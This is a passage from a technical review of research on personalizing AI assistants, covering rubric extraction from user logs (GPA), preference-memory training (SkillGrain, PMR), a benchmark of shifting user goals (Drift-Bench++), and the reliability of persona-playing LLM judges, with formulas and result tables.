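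P-GenRM and P-Check generate new criteria for each question, so they don't need a classifier to identify the task. The P-GenRM paper (Zhang et al.) gives the example of a user who wants brevity while driving and more expressive answers in casual settings. The criteria can also reflect the user's goal if the question reveals it.

But the criteria still depend on which part of the history the model reads. P-GenRM selects past choices at random to limit how much it has to process. If it draws three of this user's ten, there is a 29 per cent chance that none is about statistics. The model then has to infer the user's preferences for a lesson from three bug fixes, and the result may well be a preference for short answers. P-Check has a similar weakness, because its small model receives a summary of the user's general preferences. A summary such as "prefers short answers" would fit seven of the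 ten cases but lead to the wrong criteria for the other three.

P-GenRM already has a way to find relevant history, though it uses it for something else. When it refines its clusters of similar users, it gives each past choice a weight proportional to

exp(o · q / √d + ρ o · a / √d),

where o represents the past choice, q the current question and a the cluster, all as vectors of length d, and ρ sets how much the cluster counts. A past choice that resembles the current question gets more weight. Selecting the history in the same way, instead of at random, would give the model the three statistics answers when the user asks about statistics.

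### Separating a preference from a request

Methods that store criteria need a way to identify which parts of a user's feedback will still apply to later requests. In *Learning What to Keep*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model called SkillGrain to do this. In one example, the feedback on a draft abstract is that it is too brief and should use the terms "semantic content creation" and "data interlinking". SkillGrain splits this into three rules. It stores "make the text longer with additional useful details" and discards the two rules about terms, which concern only this abstract. The stored rules work much like a preference rubric, and the model receives them with the user's next request.

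During training, a stored list s earns the reward

R(s) = v × (c1 + ... + cD + 2^(−n)) / (D + 1).

Each c is 1 if the list handles one kind of preference correctly, such as length, and 0 if not. The number n counts details in the list that belonged only to the old request. The factor v is 1 if the model correctly chose whether to update the list, and 0 otherwise. With three kinds of preference, a perfect list receives a reward of 1. One leftover detail lowers the reward to 0.875, and a second lowers it to 0.813. Getting one preference wrong lowers the reward by 0.25, and leftover details can lower it by at most 0.25 in total. SkillGrain also receives separate signals for the wording of each rule and for the decision to keep it, so it can learn that a rule was accurate but not worth storing.

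Wang and colleagues built a benchmark from five writing tasks, with 1,498 training examples and 998 test examples. They trained on forum posts, emails and Yelp reviews, and kept product reviews and abstracts for testing only. They simulated the feedback by using fixed rules to compare a draft with five of the user's past texts, and a language model to turn the resulting corrections into ordinary sentences. The next text gets four scores out of 100, for its length, its use of words like "I", one habit of expression such as exclamation marks, and whether it avoids details from earlier requests. The table gives the average over the four scores and five tasks for three small models.

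| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored rules | 70.4 | 73.1 | 77.0 |
| Raw feedback from the previous request | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| SkillGrain's procedure without training | 69.4 | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Training only to write better answers | 80.0 | 82.2 | 85.5 |
| SkillGrain without splitting the feedback | 78.9 | 82.2 | 85.2 |
| SkillGrain | 82.0 | 84.0 | 87.3 |

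Passing on the raw feedback never helped, and it lowered the largest model's score by five points. This supports the claim that old corrections can make new answers worse. Splitting the feedback into separate rules raised scores by two to three points. But most of the improvement over the untrained models came from training them to write texts that score well, and learning what to store added only about two points.

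SkillGrain's decisions were also less reliable on new tasks. Of the rules it chose to keep, 84 to 90 per cent were reusable on its training tasks, and 80 to 82 per cent on the two new ones. SkillGrain adds rules to the list and never removes any, so wrong ones accumulate. Wang and colleagues tested only two rounds of feedback, which is too few to show how much this matters.

Some rules that SkillGrain is meant to keep are also risky. "Make the text longer" corrected one draft that was too short. If the model follows it on every later request, it may lengthen drafts that are already long enough. "Writes about 200 words" would be safer to store, because it doesn't depend on the draft that prompted it.

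SkillGrain has only two categories, which is a problem for the programmer with two preferences. Its prompt defines a rule as reusable if it applies to a different topic, and gives "make this shorter" as an example. If the programmer says this about a bug fix, SkillGrain will probably store the rule and shorten the next statistics lesson, when it should apply the rule only to debugging. The benchmark can't detect this mistake, because each user's past texts and new requests all belong to the same writing task. Wang and colleagues mention other systems that store rules with conditions for their use, which would suit this user better.

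### Goals that change during the conversation

A condition such as "only when debugging" doesn't help unless the assistant can tell what the user is doing now. Zhang and colleagues built Drift-Bench++ to test how well AI agents keep track of what users are doing when those users express themselves badly and change their minds. They started from existing benchmarks in which an agent shops online or handles requests to a shop or an airline, so a program can check the outcome.

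They first altered each request so that it no longer matched what the simulated user wanted, for example by leaving out a requirement or getting a fact wrong. They kept an altered request only if two language models independently identified the same change, the wording matched that change, and running the task confirmed that it had the expected effect. During the conversation, the user's goal may change unannounced, sometimes as the user's patience runs down and sometimes because a question from the agent makes the user reconsider. The agent can ask for clarification, but each question uses up patience, and a wrong proposal uses up more.

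The table compares an agent that never asks questions with the most successful of seven published methods for asking them. All ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The last column shows how much of the hidden intent the asking agent drew out.

| Environment | Success, never asks | Success, asks | Success after a change of goal, never asks | Success after a change of goal, asks | Hidden intent recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
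| Online shopping | 52.5% | 56.0% | 45.9% | 51.6% | 48.5% |
| Retail service | 49.9% | 70.2% | 33.3% | 59.4% | 40.0% |
| Airline service | 46.6% | 59.0% | 28.7% | 39.9% | 38.4% |

Asking the user helped in every setting, and most in retail service, where it raised success after a change of goal by 26 points. Agents that asked still recovered less than half of the hidden intent. In online shopping, agents achieved nearly half of their successes without drawing out everything the user wanted. The airline results after a change of goal varied by about seven points between runs, so the gain there is less certain.

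Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions from a deployed agent over ten weeks. Where two judges strictly agreed, 23.7 per cent of sessions showed some mismatch between the request and the user's intent. These sessions needed more tool calls and received lower scores than matched sessions without one. The simulated conversations therefore reflect a problem that real users have, though the sessions come from one company, which cannot release them.

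Drift-Bench++ tests conditions such as prices and flight changes, not preferences about explanations, and none of its agents uses a preference rubric. But unannounced changes of goal are also a problem when extracting rubrics from logs, because the user's next message may not be a reaction to the last answer. Suppose the programmer gets a one-line fix, applies it, and writes, "But why does a dictionary raise an error here?" The fix was fine, and the user has moved on from repairing the script to learning about dictionaries. But a model could easily conclude that the fix was too short and that this user wants longer explanations when debugging.

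With one label per conversation, GPA would store this message under debugging. If many experts sent similar messages, their debugging rubric could gain a criterion for longer explanations, which would annoy anyone who only wants the script to run. Labelling the intent of each turn would let GPA move such messages to the learning rubric, but the classifier would have to detect the change in intent from a single sentence.

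## Using rubrics to prompt and train models

A developer can add a rubric to a model's prompt or use it to train the model. Mondal and colleagues tried both with GPA, calling the prompting method GPA-CT (context tuning) and the training method GPA-FT (fine-tuning).

### GPA-CT

When a user sends a message, GPA-CT classifies the user's group and intent from the conversation so far. It then looks up the rubric for that intent and adds the group's criteria to the prompt as rules. For the novice with the .env file, the rules are to use basic explanations and give step-by-step guidance.

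The model stays the same, so a developer can correct a criterion and see the effect in the next answer. One model can also serve every group. But each answer requires two classifications and a longer prompt.

A misclassified user gets the wrong rubric, which can be worse than getting none. Mondal and colleagues gave a model the rubric for Indian users and tested it on writing prompts from India, the US and China. With the rubric, its answers beat those it gave without one 64.5 per cent of the time on Indian prompts, but only 42.0 per cent on US prompts and 39.2 per cent on Chinese ones. This also suggests that GPA-CT's gains come from the rubric's specific content, since general writing advice should have helped all three groups.

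### GPA-FT

GPA-FT trains a separate model for each group on pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse. A log contains only one answer per request, so a language model writes the other:

- If the user was satisfied, the real answer becomes the preferred one. The model writes a worse answer by following the other group's rubric.
- If the user was dissatisfied, the real answer becomes the dispreferred one. The model writes a better answer by following the rubric of the user's own group.

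GPA-FT then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train a model on such pairs without first building the reward model that RLHF needs. If S is the conversation, A+ the preferred answer and A− the dispreferred one, the loss is

L = −E[log σ(β log(π(A+ | S) / πref(A+ | S)) − β log(π(A− | S) / πref(A− | S)))].

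Here π is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and πref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. E is the average over all pairs, and σ is the same function as in PARL's margin product. A higher β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. Training lowers L by making preferred answers more likely than under the frozen copy, and dispreferred answers less likely.

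At the start, the two models agree, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Mondal and colleagues set β to 0.1. If training makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the dispreferred one half as likely, the value inside σ becomes 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626. (Their paper prints a shorter formula, without the minus sign or the frozen copy, but their training settings match the standard loss.)

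To answer a user, GPA-FT identifies the user's group and runs that group's model. It doesn't classify the user's intent or put a rubric in the prompt, so the model has to recognize the task itself. In the earlier version of the GPA paper, Mondal and colleagues recommend this method when answers must be fast or the model is too small to follow prompts well. GPA-FT is less flexible than GPA-CT because a corrected criterion has no effect until the developer rewrites the training pairs and retrains the model.

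### The other group's rubric as a bad example

GPA-FT assumes that a novice who liked an answer would dislike one written for experts. But two groups may both like something and differ only in how much, as with the humorous titles in the writing rubrics.

Expert programmers cared more than novices about error handling. If a novice thanks the assistant for a script, GPA-FT may write a second version that handles errors better and label it as worse. The novice model shouldn't be trained to avoid error handling just because novices may not think to ask for it.

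The assumption affects only the answers that users liked. If GPA's data had the same mix of signals as WildFeedback, these would make up about 23 per cent of the pairs. They could still have a large effect, because DPO gives more weight to pairs whose labels disagree with the model's current ranking, and reversed labels are likely to disagree with it.

Mondal and colleagues checked the quality of the answers they generated. A language model marked each one as valid if it met at least two aspects of the rubric and contained nothing toxic. They then retrained on only the valid answers and got nearly the same results. For US writing, the win rate against the untrained model was 61.9 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent before filtering. This check shows that the answers follow the rubric they were written for, but not that the other group dislikes them. In a small human study, the participants,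 who included two novices, mostly preferred answers tailored to their own level. That supports the assumption for whole answers, but it doesn't show which criteria novices dislike.

Even with this flaw, the generated answers seem useful. Mondal and colleagues also trained models with KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad and so doesn't need pairs. A GPT-4o judge compared the results on Copilot conversations.

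| Comparison | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| KTO on real answers alone, against the untrained model | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| KTO on real and generated answers, against the untrained model | 67.6% | 32.4% |
| DPO on the pairs, against the untrained model | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DPO on the pairs, against KTO on real and generated answers | 61.5% | 38.5% |

The users' reactions alone barely improved the model, and adding the generated answers raised the win rate by 14 points. Some of that gain may come from having twice as much data. A developer could avoid the doubtful assumption by writing the worse answer so that it violates the criteria of the user's own group. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods.

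### Comparisons with simpler methods

The main experiments compare GPA with three simpler methods, all using the same underlying model:

- **Base:** the model answers with no information about the group.
- **Persona:** the prompt tells the model to tailor its answer to, for example, a novice user in programming.
- **Invented criteria:** the model first describes in a few sentences what such a user expects from a chatbot, and then receives its own description in the prompt.

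GPT-4o judged each pair of answers in the role of a group member. The table shows GPA's win and loss percentages for Llama 3 8B, with ties left out. The programming conversations come from Copilot and the writing ones from WildChat.

| Comparison | Novice programmers | Expert programmers | US writers | Chinese writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPA-CT against base | 65.8–25.0 | 57.1–42.0 | 45.5–53.5 | 58.5–23.9 |
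| GPA-CT against persona | 60.4–32.0 | 61.1–38.3 | 55.5–42.5 | 53.6–28.7 |
| GPA-CT against invented criteria | 56.4–37.4 | 57.4–41.5 | 67.0–31.0 | 52.1–32.3 |
| GPA-FT against base | 71.3–25.9 | 53.2–40.6 | 55.0–26.5 | 55.2–20.8 |
| GPA-FT against persona | 71.0–27.8 | 58.8–40.6 | 77.0–21.5 | 35.2–40.8 |
| GPA-FT against invented criteria | 66.9–32.2 | 59.7–39.8 | 85.0–14.5 | 28.2–54.9 |

GPA won 21 of the 24 comparisons. GPA-FT did best for novices and for US writers, the two groups with the most data.

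The worst result is for Chinese writers, where GPA-FT, trained on users' reactions, lost to criteria based on guesses about what they want. The percentages fit a test set of about 71 prompts, with 20 wins and 39 losses, which is unlikely to be chance. The training set had only 720 conversations. GPA-FT also lost to invented criteria for novices on WildChat, by 45.1 to 54.8 per cent, in a test that counted only the judge's more confident decisions. Novices, like Chinese writers, were the smaller of the two groups compared.

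GPA-CT's loss to the base model on US writing is less clear. The percentages fit 91 wins and 107 losses on 200 prompts, a gap that could easily be chance. When only confident decisions were counted, GPA-CT won by 54.1 to 45.9 per cent. In another test, on 50 prompts, the US rubric beat the base model 64.1 per cent of the time. Mondal and colleagues don't explain why these results differ so much. With Gemma 2 9B, the other model they tested, GPA-CT had a similar loss to the base model for expert programmers, by 54.3 to 44.9 per cent.

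Mondal and colleagues conclude that Llama and Gemma already lean towards expert and Western preferences, because the base model was hardest to beat for experts and US users. The evidence is weaker for US users than for experts, because GPA-FT beat the base model about as often on US writing as on Chinese writing. In the test with 50 prompts per country, GPA-CT's win rate over the base model was also higher for the USA than for India or China.

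The gains were also much smaller in education than in programming. In education, GPA-CT won 51 to 55 per cent of confident decisions against each of the three simpler methods.

The design favours GPA in two ways. First, GPT-4o extracted GPA's rubrics, while the small model being tested had to invent its own criteria. Some of GPA's advantage may therefore come from GPT-4o being better at writing criteria, rather than from the logs. Having GPT-4o invent criteria for novices without the logs would separate the two effects. Second, GPA-FT is the only trained model in the table. It would be fairer to compare it with a model trained on pairs written from invented criteria.

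The table should also be read with some caution because some of its figures are inconsistent. For experts, GPA-FT's wins, losses and ties against the persona prompt add up to 104 per cent.

### When training beats prompting

Mondal and colleagues say that GPA-FT works better with plenty of data and GPA-CT with little, and that GPA-CT outperformed GPA-FT for Chinese users and experts. But in their direct comparisons for experts, GPA-FT beat GPA-CT by 53.1 to 38.4 per cent with Llama and 69.0 to 31.0 with Gemma on Copilot, and by 56.2 to 43.8 with Llama on WildChat. The claim about experts may rest on the comparisons with the base model, where GPA-CT had the higher win rate with Llama, at 57.1 per cent against 53.2 for GPA-FT.

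The broader claim about data is better supported. The table lists all six direct comparisons for Llama, sorted by group size. The WildChat programming figures include only confident decisions.

| Group | Conversations | GPA-FT wins | GPA-CT wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| US writers, WildChat | 8,000 | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Expert programmers, WildChat | 6,000 | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Novice programmers, Copilot | 5,800 | 63.1% | 36.6% |
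| Expert programmers, Copilot | 2,200 | 53.1% | 38.4% |
| Novice programmers, WildChat | 2,000 | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| Chinese writers, WildChat | 800 | 39.4% | 40.8% |

GPA-FT won for the four larger groups, and GPA-CT was ahead for the two smaller ones, though only by about one prompt for Chinese writers. This suggests that training becomes worthwhile at roughly 2,000 conversations, but the Gemma results don't fit that pattern. With Gemma, GPA-FT's lead was much larger for the 2,200 expert conversations than for the 5,800 novice ones, where it won by only 53.5 to 46.5. The amount of data is probably one of several factors, so a developer would need to try both methods.

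### Answers that had drawn complaints

These win rates depend on a judge's estimate of what a group would like. Mondal and colleagues also tested the methods on about a hundred WildChat programming answers that real users had complained about. They used GPA-CT and each simpler method to generate new answers to the same requests. GPT-4o was shown the original answer and the complaint, then chose between the new answer from GPA-CT and the one from a simpler method.

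| Comparison | GPA-CT wins | GPA-CT loses |
|---|---|---|
| Against base | 69.6% | 29.4% |
| Against persona | 65.7% | 33.3% |
| Against invented criteria | 76.7% | 21.4% |

Given how Mondal and colleagues prompted the judge, this result doesn't support their reading that GPA-CT produces less dissatisfaction. They asked which new answer is so different from the original that the user wouldn't repeat the complaint, and ended the prompt by telling the judge to decide only on how different the answers are.

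A new answer can differ from the original and be just as bad. For example, if a user complains that a command fails, the new answer might give another command that also fails, or discuss an unrelated topic. GPA-CT also has an advantage on this measure, because its extra rules push the model away from its usual style, which probably resembles that of the original ChatGPT answer. The test would be more informative if the judge decided whether each new answer resolved the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments suggest this is possible, since their automatic check agreed well with humans when the correct fix was known.

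### General ability

Training a model to suit one group could make it worse at other tasks. Mondal and colleagues tested this with two benchmarks. MT-Bench scores answers to two-part questions from 1 to 10. In Arena-Hard, a judge compared each trained model's answers to demanding user prompts with answers from Llama without this training.

| Model | MT-Bench score | Arena-Hard wins | Arena-Hard losses |
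|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 8.32 | – | – |
| GPA-FT for novices | 8.33 | 49.1% | 39.1% |
| GPA-FT for experts | 8.21 | 47.9% | 42.9% |
| GPA-FT for US writers | 8.26 | 47.6% | 43.8% |
| GPA-FT for Chinese writers | 8.30 | 48.5% | 38.3% |

Training did little or no damage on either benchmark. The small drops in MT-Bench scores are no cause for concern.

The Arena-Hard gains make the earlier win rates harder to interpret. The judge on this benchmark was not asked to judge for any particular group, yet it preferred all four trained models to the original. Among the programming models, the novice model gained the most, although basic explanations seem unlikely to help on demanding prompts. Training on these pairs seems to have made Llama's answers more appealing in general. If so, part of GPA-FT's lead over the base model does not come from matching group preferences. The pairs could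 have this effect if the generated answers, most of which were probably the preferred ones, were better written than the originals.

Mondal and colleagues don't report the same benchmarks for GPA-CT. Those results are needed too, because a rule such as "use basic explanations" could lead a model to leave out something important.

### Stronger models and rubrics as rewards

Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B were small models when they came out in 2024, and Mondal and colleagues report no tests of GPA on larger ones. A stronger model could change the results in either direction. It would follow rules more reliably, which should help GPA-CT, but it would also better predict what novices tend to want, so the criteria it invents would be harder to beat.

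Later research on training with rubrics has mostly used them as rewards, the approach that Shan and Shao survey. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores each against a rubric, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), where "group" means the set of answers, not a group of users. This method rewards an answer for meeting the user's criteria and doesn't require a bad example from another group of users.

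Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on WildChat prompts, using the rubrics they had generated from the prompt alone. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from about 17 to 21 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter model, 29 to 39 for a 7-billion one, and 40 to 44 for a newer 4-billion one. Three models are too few to show whether the benefit shrinks as models improve.

*Rubricon* (2026) describes a similar experiment, which trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 health questions and marked its answers to 500 others against expert-written rubrics. At every checkpoint, the model scored higher when trained with *Rubricon*'s generated rubrics than with a rival generator's. Neither experiment involved user groups, but marking against expert-written rubrics would transfer well to GPA. Novices could write their own criteria for a set of new questions, and a judge could apply them without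 having to imagine what a novice wants.

### Training what an assistant remembers

A rubric can also help train a skill that the user never sees directly. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to teach an assistant what to remember about each user. The method, PMR, trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads a long history in chunks and rewrites a short summary of the user after each one. At the end, the model answers a question about the user from the summary alone.

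Ordinary GRPO rewards the model only for a correct final answer. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.433. Every word in a successful attempt then gets a credit of 1.73, and every word in a failed one gets −0.58. A useful note that the user has become vegetarian therefore gets the same credit as an irrelevant detail in the same summary.

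PMR divides the credit more finely with a rubric that covers a memory's completeness, timeliness, consistency, conciseness and relevance. A language model writes the rubric by comparing successful and failed attempts and describing what went wrong. Failures common to many users go into a shared layer. A second layer for each user contains only what the shared layer misses. It can be empty, as a GPA rubric can be when two groups want the same thing. For a user whose tastes changed often, the second layer included a rule to treat any preference older than two conversations as out of date.

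During training, a frozen copy of the model reads each summary with the rubric in its prompt. If it finds a word more likely than the model in training does without the rubric, the word earns extra credit:

credit = A × [1 + λm(w − 1)].

A is the ordinary GRPO credit, and w measures how strongly the rubric supports the word, from 1 to 1.28. The factor m is near 0 for words copied from the previous summary and near 1 for new ones, and λ is 0.5. The rubric can therefore add at most 14 per cent, which would raise the credit of 1.73 to 1.97. PMR changes the credit only in successful attempts, so a poor rubric can't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded.

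The table compares PMR with the best of nine other methods on each test. The model's training data included part of PersonaMem, a benchmark of simulated users, but nothing from the other three benchmarks.

| Test | PMR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem, shorter histories | 76.8 | 67.5 |
| PersonaMem, longer histories | 69.5 | 58.7 |
| PrefEval, stated preferences | 87.6 | 83.4 |
| PrefEval, implied preferences | 70.7 | 68.6 |
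| PersonaBench, four noise levels | 25.1 to 33.6 | 24.1 to 32.2 |
| PERMA, four settings | 54.0 to 63.8 | 53.9 to 62.8 |

PMR came first on every test, but its lead shrank from about ten points on PersonaMem to between zero and four on the unfamiliar benchmarks. The PersonaMem lead is also uncertain, because PMR and the next-best method may have been tested on different questions. Training used 423 of the 589 questions with shorter histories, which leaves 166 for testing. The next-best method's score matches 112 correct answers out of 166, but PMR's score doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 166. It does match 142 out of 185, though it could instead be an average over several runs.

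Han and colleagues also removed parts of the rubric to see what each contributed. On PersonaMem's shorter histories, accuracy was 62.2 per cent without any credit from the rubric, 70.3 with only the shared layer, and 76.8 with both layers. The layer for each user added three to seven points in each of the six settings they tested.

Not every user benefited from this second layer. Han and colleagues divided PersonaMem's 20 simulated users into four groups by how often their preferences changed and how often they talked to the assistant. Users with stable preferences gained the most. For those who talked often and whose preferences changed often, accuracy was 4.4 points lower than with the shared layer alone. If the test questions were spread evenly over the groups, this could be a difference of only two questions. Han and colleagues suggest that these users' preferences may change before enough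 evidence about them builds up.

PMR discards the rubrics after training, and the model works without them, as in GPA-FT. This makes the assistant cheaper to run, but a user whose preferences have changed can't correct the rubric.

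## Persona judges and persona benchmarks

GPA's win rates come from GPT-4o's predictions of what a novice or a US writer would like, and PMR's scores come from an answer key about simulated users. Both tests use personas instead of real people. When researchers evaluate a method, they use personas as a competing method, as a judge, and as the basis of a benchmark.

A persona such as the novice with the .env file can serve as a rival method, a judge, or the basis of a benchmark. To use it as a rival method, a developer puts "You are helping a novice programmer" in the assistant's prompt and compares the answer with one written from a rubric. To use it as a judge, the developer tells another model to imagine being the novice and pick the better answer. To build a persona benchmark, the developer invents a novice with fixed preferences and writes test questions whose right answers follow from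 them.

The table shows how researchers tested the main extraction methods. It includes Palate, a July 2026 benchmark described in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*. Palate has a rubric for each of five real users of role-playing chatbots.

| Method | Main rivals | Persona-playing judge? | What decided the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPA | Persona prompt, invented criteria, base model | Yes, GPT-4o | The judge's choice |
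| PARL | Models imitating the user's writing | No | The user's own text |
| P-GenRM | SynthesizeMe persona, trained reward models | No | Real users' choices in PRISM and Chatbot Arena |
| P-Check | SynthesizeMe persona, free-form reasoning | No | Real users' choices in PRISM and Chatbot Arena, plus BESPOKE |
| PMR | Other memory methods | No | Answer keys of PersonaMem and three other benchmarks |
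| Palate | General rubric | No | Satisfaction labels from the five users |

Mondal and colleagues compared GPA with personas, and also used personas as the judge, on conversations held out from their own logs. They report no test of GPA on a public persona benchmark. WildChat is public but has no answer key, and MT-Bench and Arena-Hard don't describe the user. GPA is the only method in the table whose main results depend on a model's prediction of what someone would prefer.

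### How a persona-playing judge decides

Mondal and colleagues give GPT-4o the conversation so far and two candidate answers. They prompt it to imagine itself as, for example, a novice user in programming, to reason step by step about which answer it would prefer, and to reply with A, B or "can't decide". They run each comparison in both orders and average the results, in case the model favours an answer because of its position.

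In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), Dong, Hu and Collier gave models personas and compared their verdicts with the choices of the people the personas described. Agreement was low and inconsistent, which they attributed to personas too simple to predict much. They then had the models rate the certainty of their verdicts. When the rating was high, agreement on two-way choices rose above 80 per cent, higher than for other people judging on the same person's behalf.

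A threshold like this improves accuracy by leaving out the hard cases. Suppose a judge is right in 60 per cent of all comparisons and in 80 per cent of the third that it decides with high confidence. It is then right in only half of the rest, which is no better than guessing. A win rate among confident decisions therefore does not measure how well the judge does on the comparisons that the threshold removed.

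Mondal and colleagues followed this advice and reported a second set of results counting only decisions with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. This threshold can exclude many decisions. For Chinese writers, GPA-CT's win rates against all three simpler methods suggest that 35 prompts remained, about half of the test set. The threshold raised its win rate over the base model, excluding ties, from 71 to 89 per cent. In other comparisons it reduced the winner's lead, and nobody has checked which set of results is closer to what people would choose.

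The confidence scale also fits GPA poorly. It reserves scores above 80 for cases where the user profile gives "direct and explicit evidence", but GPA's judge receives no profile, only the name of the group, the domain and the conversation. Much of the judge's confidence must come from a general idea of what novices are like. The threshold probably keeps comparisons that match this idea and drops those where one could have learned something unexpected from the log.

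Newer results also suggest that a description of a person adds little. In the P-GenRM experiments, PRISM users' self-descriptions improved o3's predictions of their choices by less than a point. A persona such as "a novice user in programming" contains less information than those self-descriptions. But it may be easier to guess whether a beginner wants a term explained than which answer someone prefers on a controversial topic.

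Palate tested a related skill, writing the user's next message. It replayed real conversations from five users and asked a judge to tell the real message from a model's. A model given a short written profile of the user fooled the judge 24 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent without the profile. Models fine-tuned on each user's own messages did so 56 per cent of the time. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that the judge couldn't tell the two apart. The profiles evidently left out most of what made these users recognizable.

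### From the judge's choice to the group's preference

Mondal and colleagues want to show that novices prefer GPA's answers. They have measured that GPT-4o prefers them when it plays a novice. The step from one to the other needs four premises:

1. GPT-4o responds to the content of the answers, not to their order or authorship.
2. It chooses differently as a novice than it would with no role.
3. Its idea of a novice matches what real novices would choose.
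4. The answer that novices pick from a pair is also the one that would have helped them in their own conversation.

The design supports the premise about content fairly well. Swapping the order of the answers controls for position bias. Models can also favour their own writing, but Llama or Gemma writes both answers in the GPA-CT comparisons, so GPT-4o is not judging its own writing there.

The evidence on whether the judge's role affects its choices is mixed. GPA-FT also won on Arena-Hard, where the judge had no role. But GPT-4o mostly rejected the Indian rubric's answers to US and Chinese prompts, which suggests that the role or the prompt made a difference. A direct test would show GPT-4o the same two answers twice, once in the role of a novice and once in the role of an expert. If its choice rarely changed, that would suggest the role has very little effect.

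The premise about helping users in their own conversation is weak for programming. A user with a broken script can run the suggested command and see whether it works, but GPT-4o judges only the text. It might well pick a clear, patient, numbered answer that contains a wrong command.

The remaining question is whether GPT-4o's concept of a novice matches real novices. GPA's design is circular on this question, because GPT-4o labelled the users and their satisfaction, wrote the rubrics, and judged the answers written from those rubrics.

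Random errors in GPT-4o's idea of novices would not inflate the results. Suppose that it matches a real novice's choice with probability a, and that its errors have nothing to do with which method produced the answer. The observed win rate is then

w = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p),

where p is the win rate that real novices would give. Such errors pull w towards 50 per cent. Leaving out ties, GPA-CT won 72 per cent of its comparisons with the base model for novice programmers on Copilot. If a were 0.8, the true figure would be higher, at about 87 per cent.

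Errors that favour GPA are more worrying. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly believes that novices love analogies. It adds "uses analogies" to the rubric, Llama follows the rubric, and GPT-4o rewards Llama for the analogies. If beliefs like this decided a share b of the comparisons in GPA's favour, and the rest were coin tosses, the win rate would be

w = b + (1 − b) / 2.

If b were 45 per cent, GPA would win 72 per cent of comparisons without any real advantage. A b of 45 per cent is large, so circularity seems unlikely to explain the whole result for novices. For experts, GPA-CT won 58 per cent of comparisons, and a b of only 15 per cent would be enough to explain that.

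The judge doesn't automatically favor GPA, though. For Chinese writers, it preferred invented criteria to GPA-FT, even though GPT-4o had written the rubrics behind GPA-FT's training data. The persona prompt should also benefit from the judge's stereotypes, to the extent that Llama shares them, so comparisons with the persona prompt are probably less biased than comparisons with the base model.

### GPA's human study

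To address this problem, Mondal and colleagues ran a study with ten people. Two raters from India and two from the USA judged answers in 40 writing conversations. Two novices and four experts judged answers in 30 programming conversations. The novices were students in introductory university courses with less than a year of coding experience, and the experts were doctoral students in computer science with more than three years.

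| Raters | GPT-4o agreed with them | They agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| India, writing | 78.5% | 0.79 |
| USA, writing | 68.5% | 0.65 |
| Novice programmers | 81.2% | 0.77 |
| Expert programmers | 73.5% | 0.72 |

(For experts, the paper's text gives GPT-4o's agreement as 69 per cent instead of 73.5.)

Mondal and colleagues describe these figures as Cohen's kappa, but they look like plain agreement rates. The paper reports that novices matched each other in 79 per cent of cases with a kappa of 0.77, but 79 per cent agreement would normally give a kappa of around 0.6. If the last column does show plain rates, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, which is the most we could expect of a judge.

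The sample is small. If the US raters judged all 40 conversations, the 68.5 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. There were no raters from China, so only GPT-4o's judgments support the results for Chinese writers.

A bigger limitation is that each pair the programmers compared had one answer tailored to novices and one tailored to experts. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o can tell which of those two suits a beginner. In the main experiments it had the harder task of choosing between two answers meant for novices, one from GPA and one from a persona prompt. We can't infer how well it did there from the 81 per cent match in the programmer study.

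The instructions may also have raised agreement. Participants were told that the answers came from models trying to cater to different levels of expertise, and were asked which answer fitted "your own understanding and experience". A participant who had just signed up as a novice could easily take this as a request to pick the answer meant for beginners. None of the ten raters had written the requests, either, so none could say whether an answer solved a problem of their own.

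A better study would have novices and experts bring their own questions, then choose between GPA's answer and the persona prompt's without knowing what the comparison was about. Even 200 of their choices would be more informative than thousands made by GPT-4o.

### When judges agree with each other

A cheaper remedy for circularity is to add judges from other companies. When two such models rejudged part of Palate's results, the large differences between chatbots mostly held. This kind of agreement shows that a result doesn't depend on one model, but people might still disagree with it, because the models may make the same mistakes.

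*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models rated each answer. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Quality | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
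| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

Mukherjee and colleagues class the first two qualities as subjective. On these, the models agreed with each other about as well as people did, but agreement between models and people was only 58 to 66 per cent as high as agreement among people. On task quality, where a rater can check whether the answer met set requirements, it was 88 per cent as high.

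The "geometry" in the title is a way of picturing this, with each rater's scores, centred on their average, treated as a vector. The cosine of the angle between two raters' vectors is their correlation. If judges agree with each other but not with people, their vectors point in similar directions, away from the human one, so averaging more judges gives a steadier estimate of the wrong direction. Fine-tuning the judges on human ratings made them use more of the scale but hardly changed the direction of their vectors.

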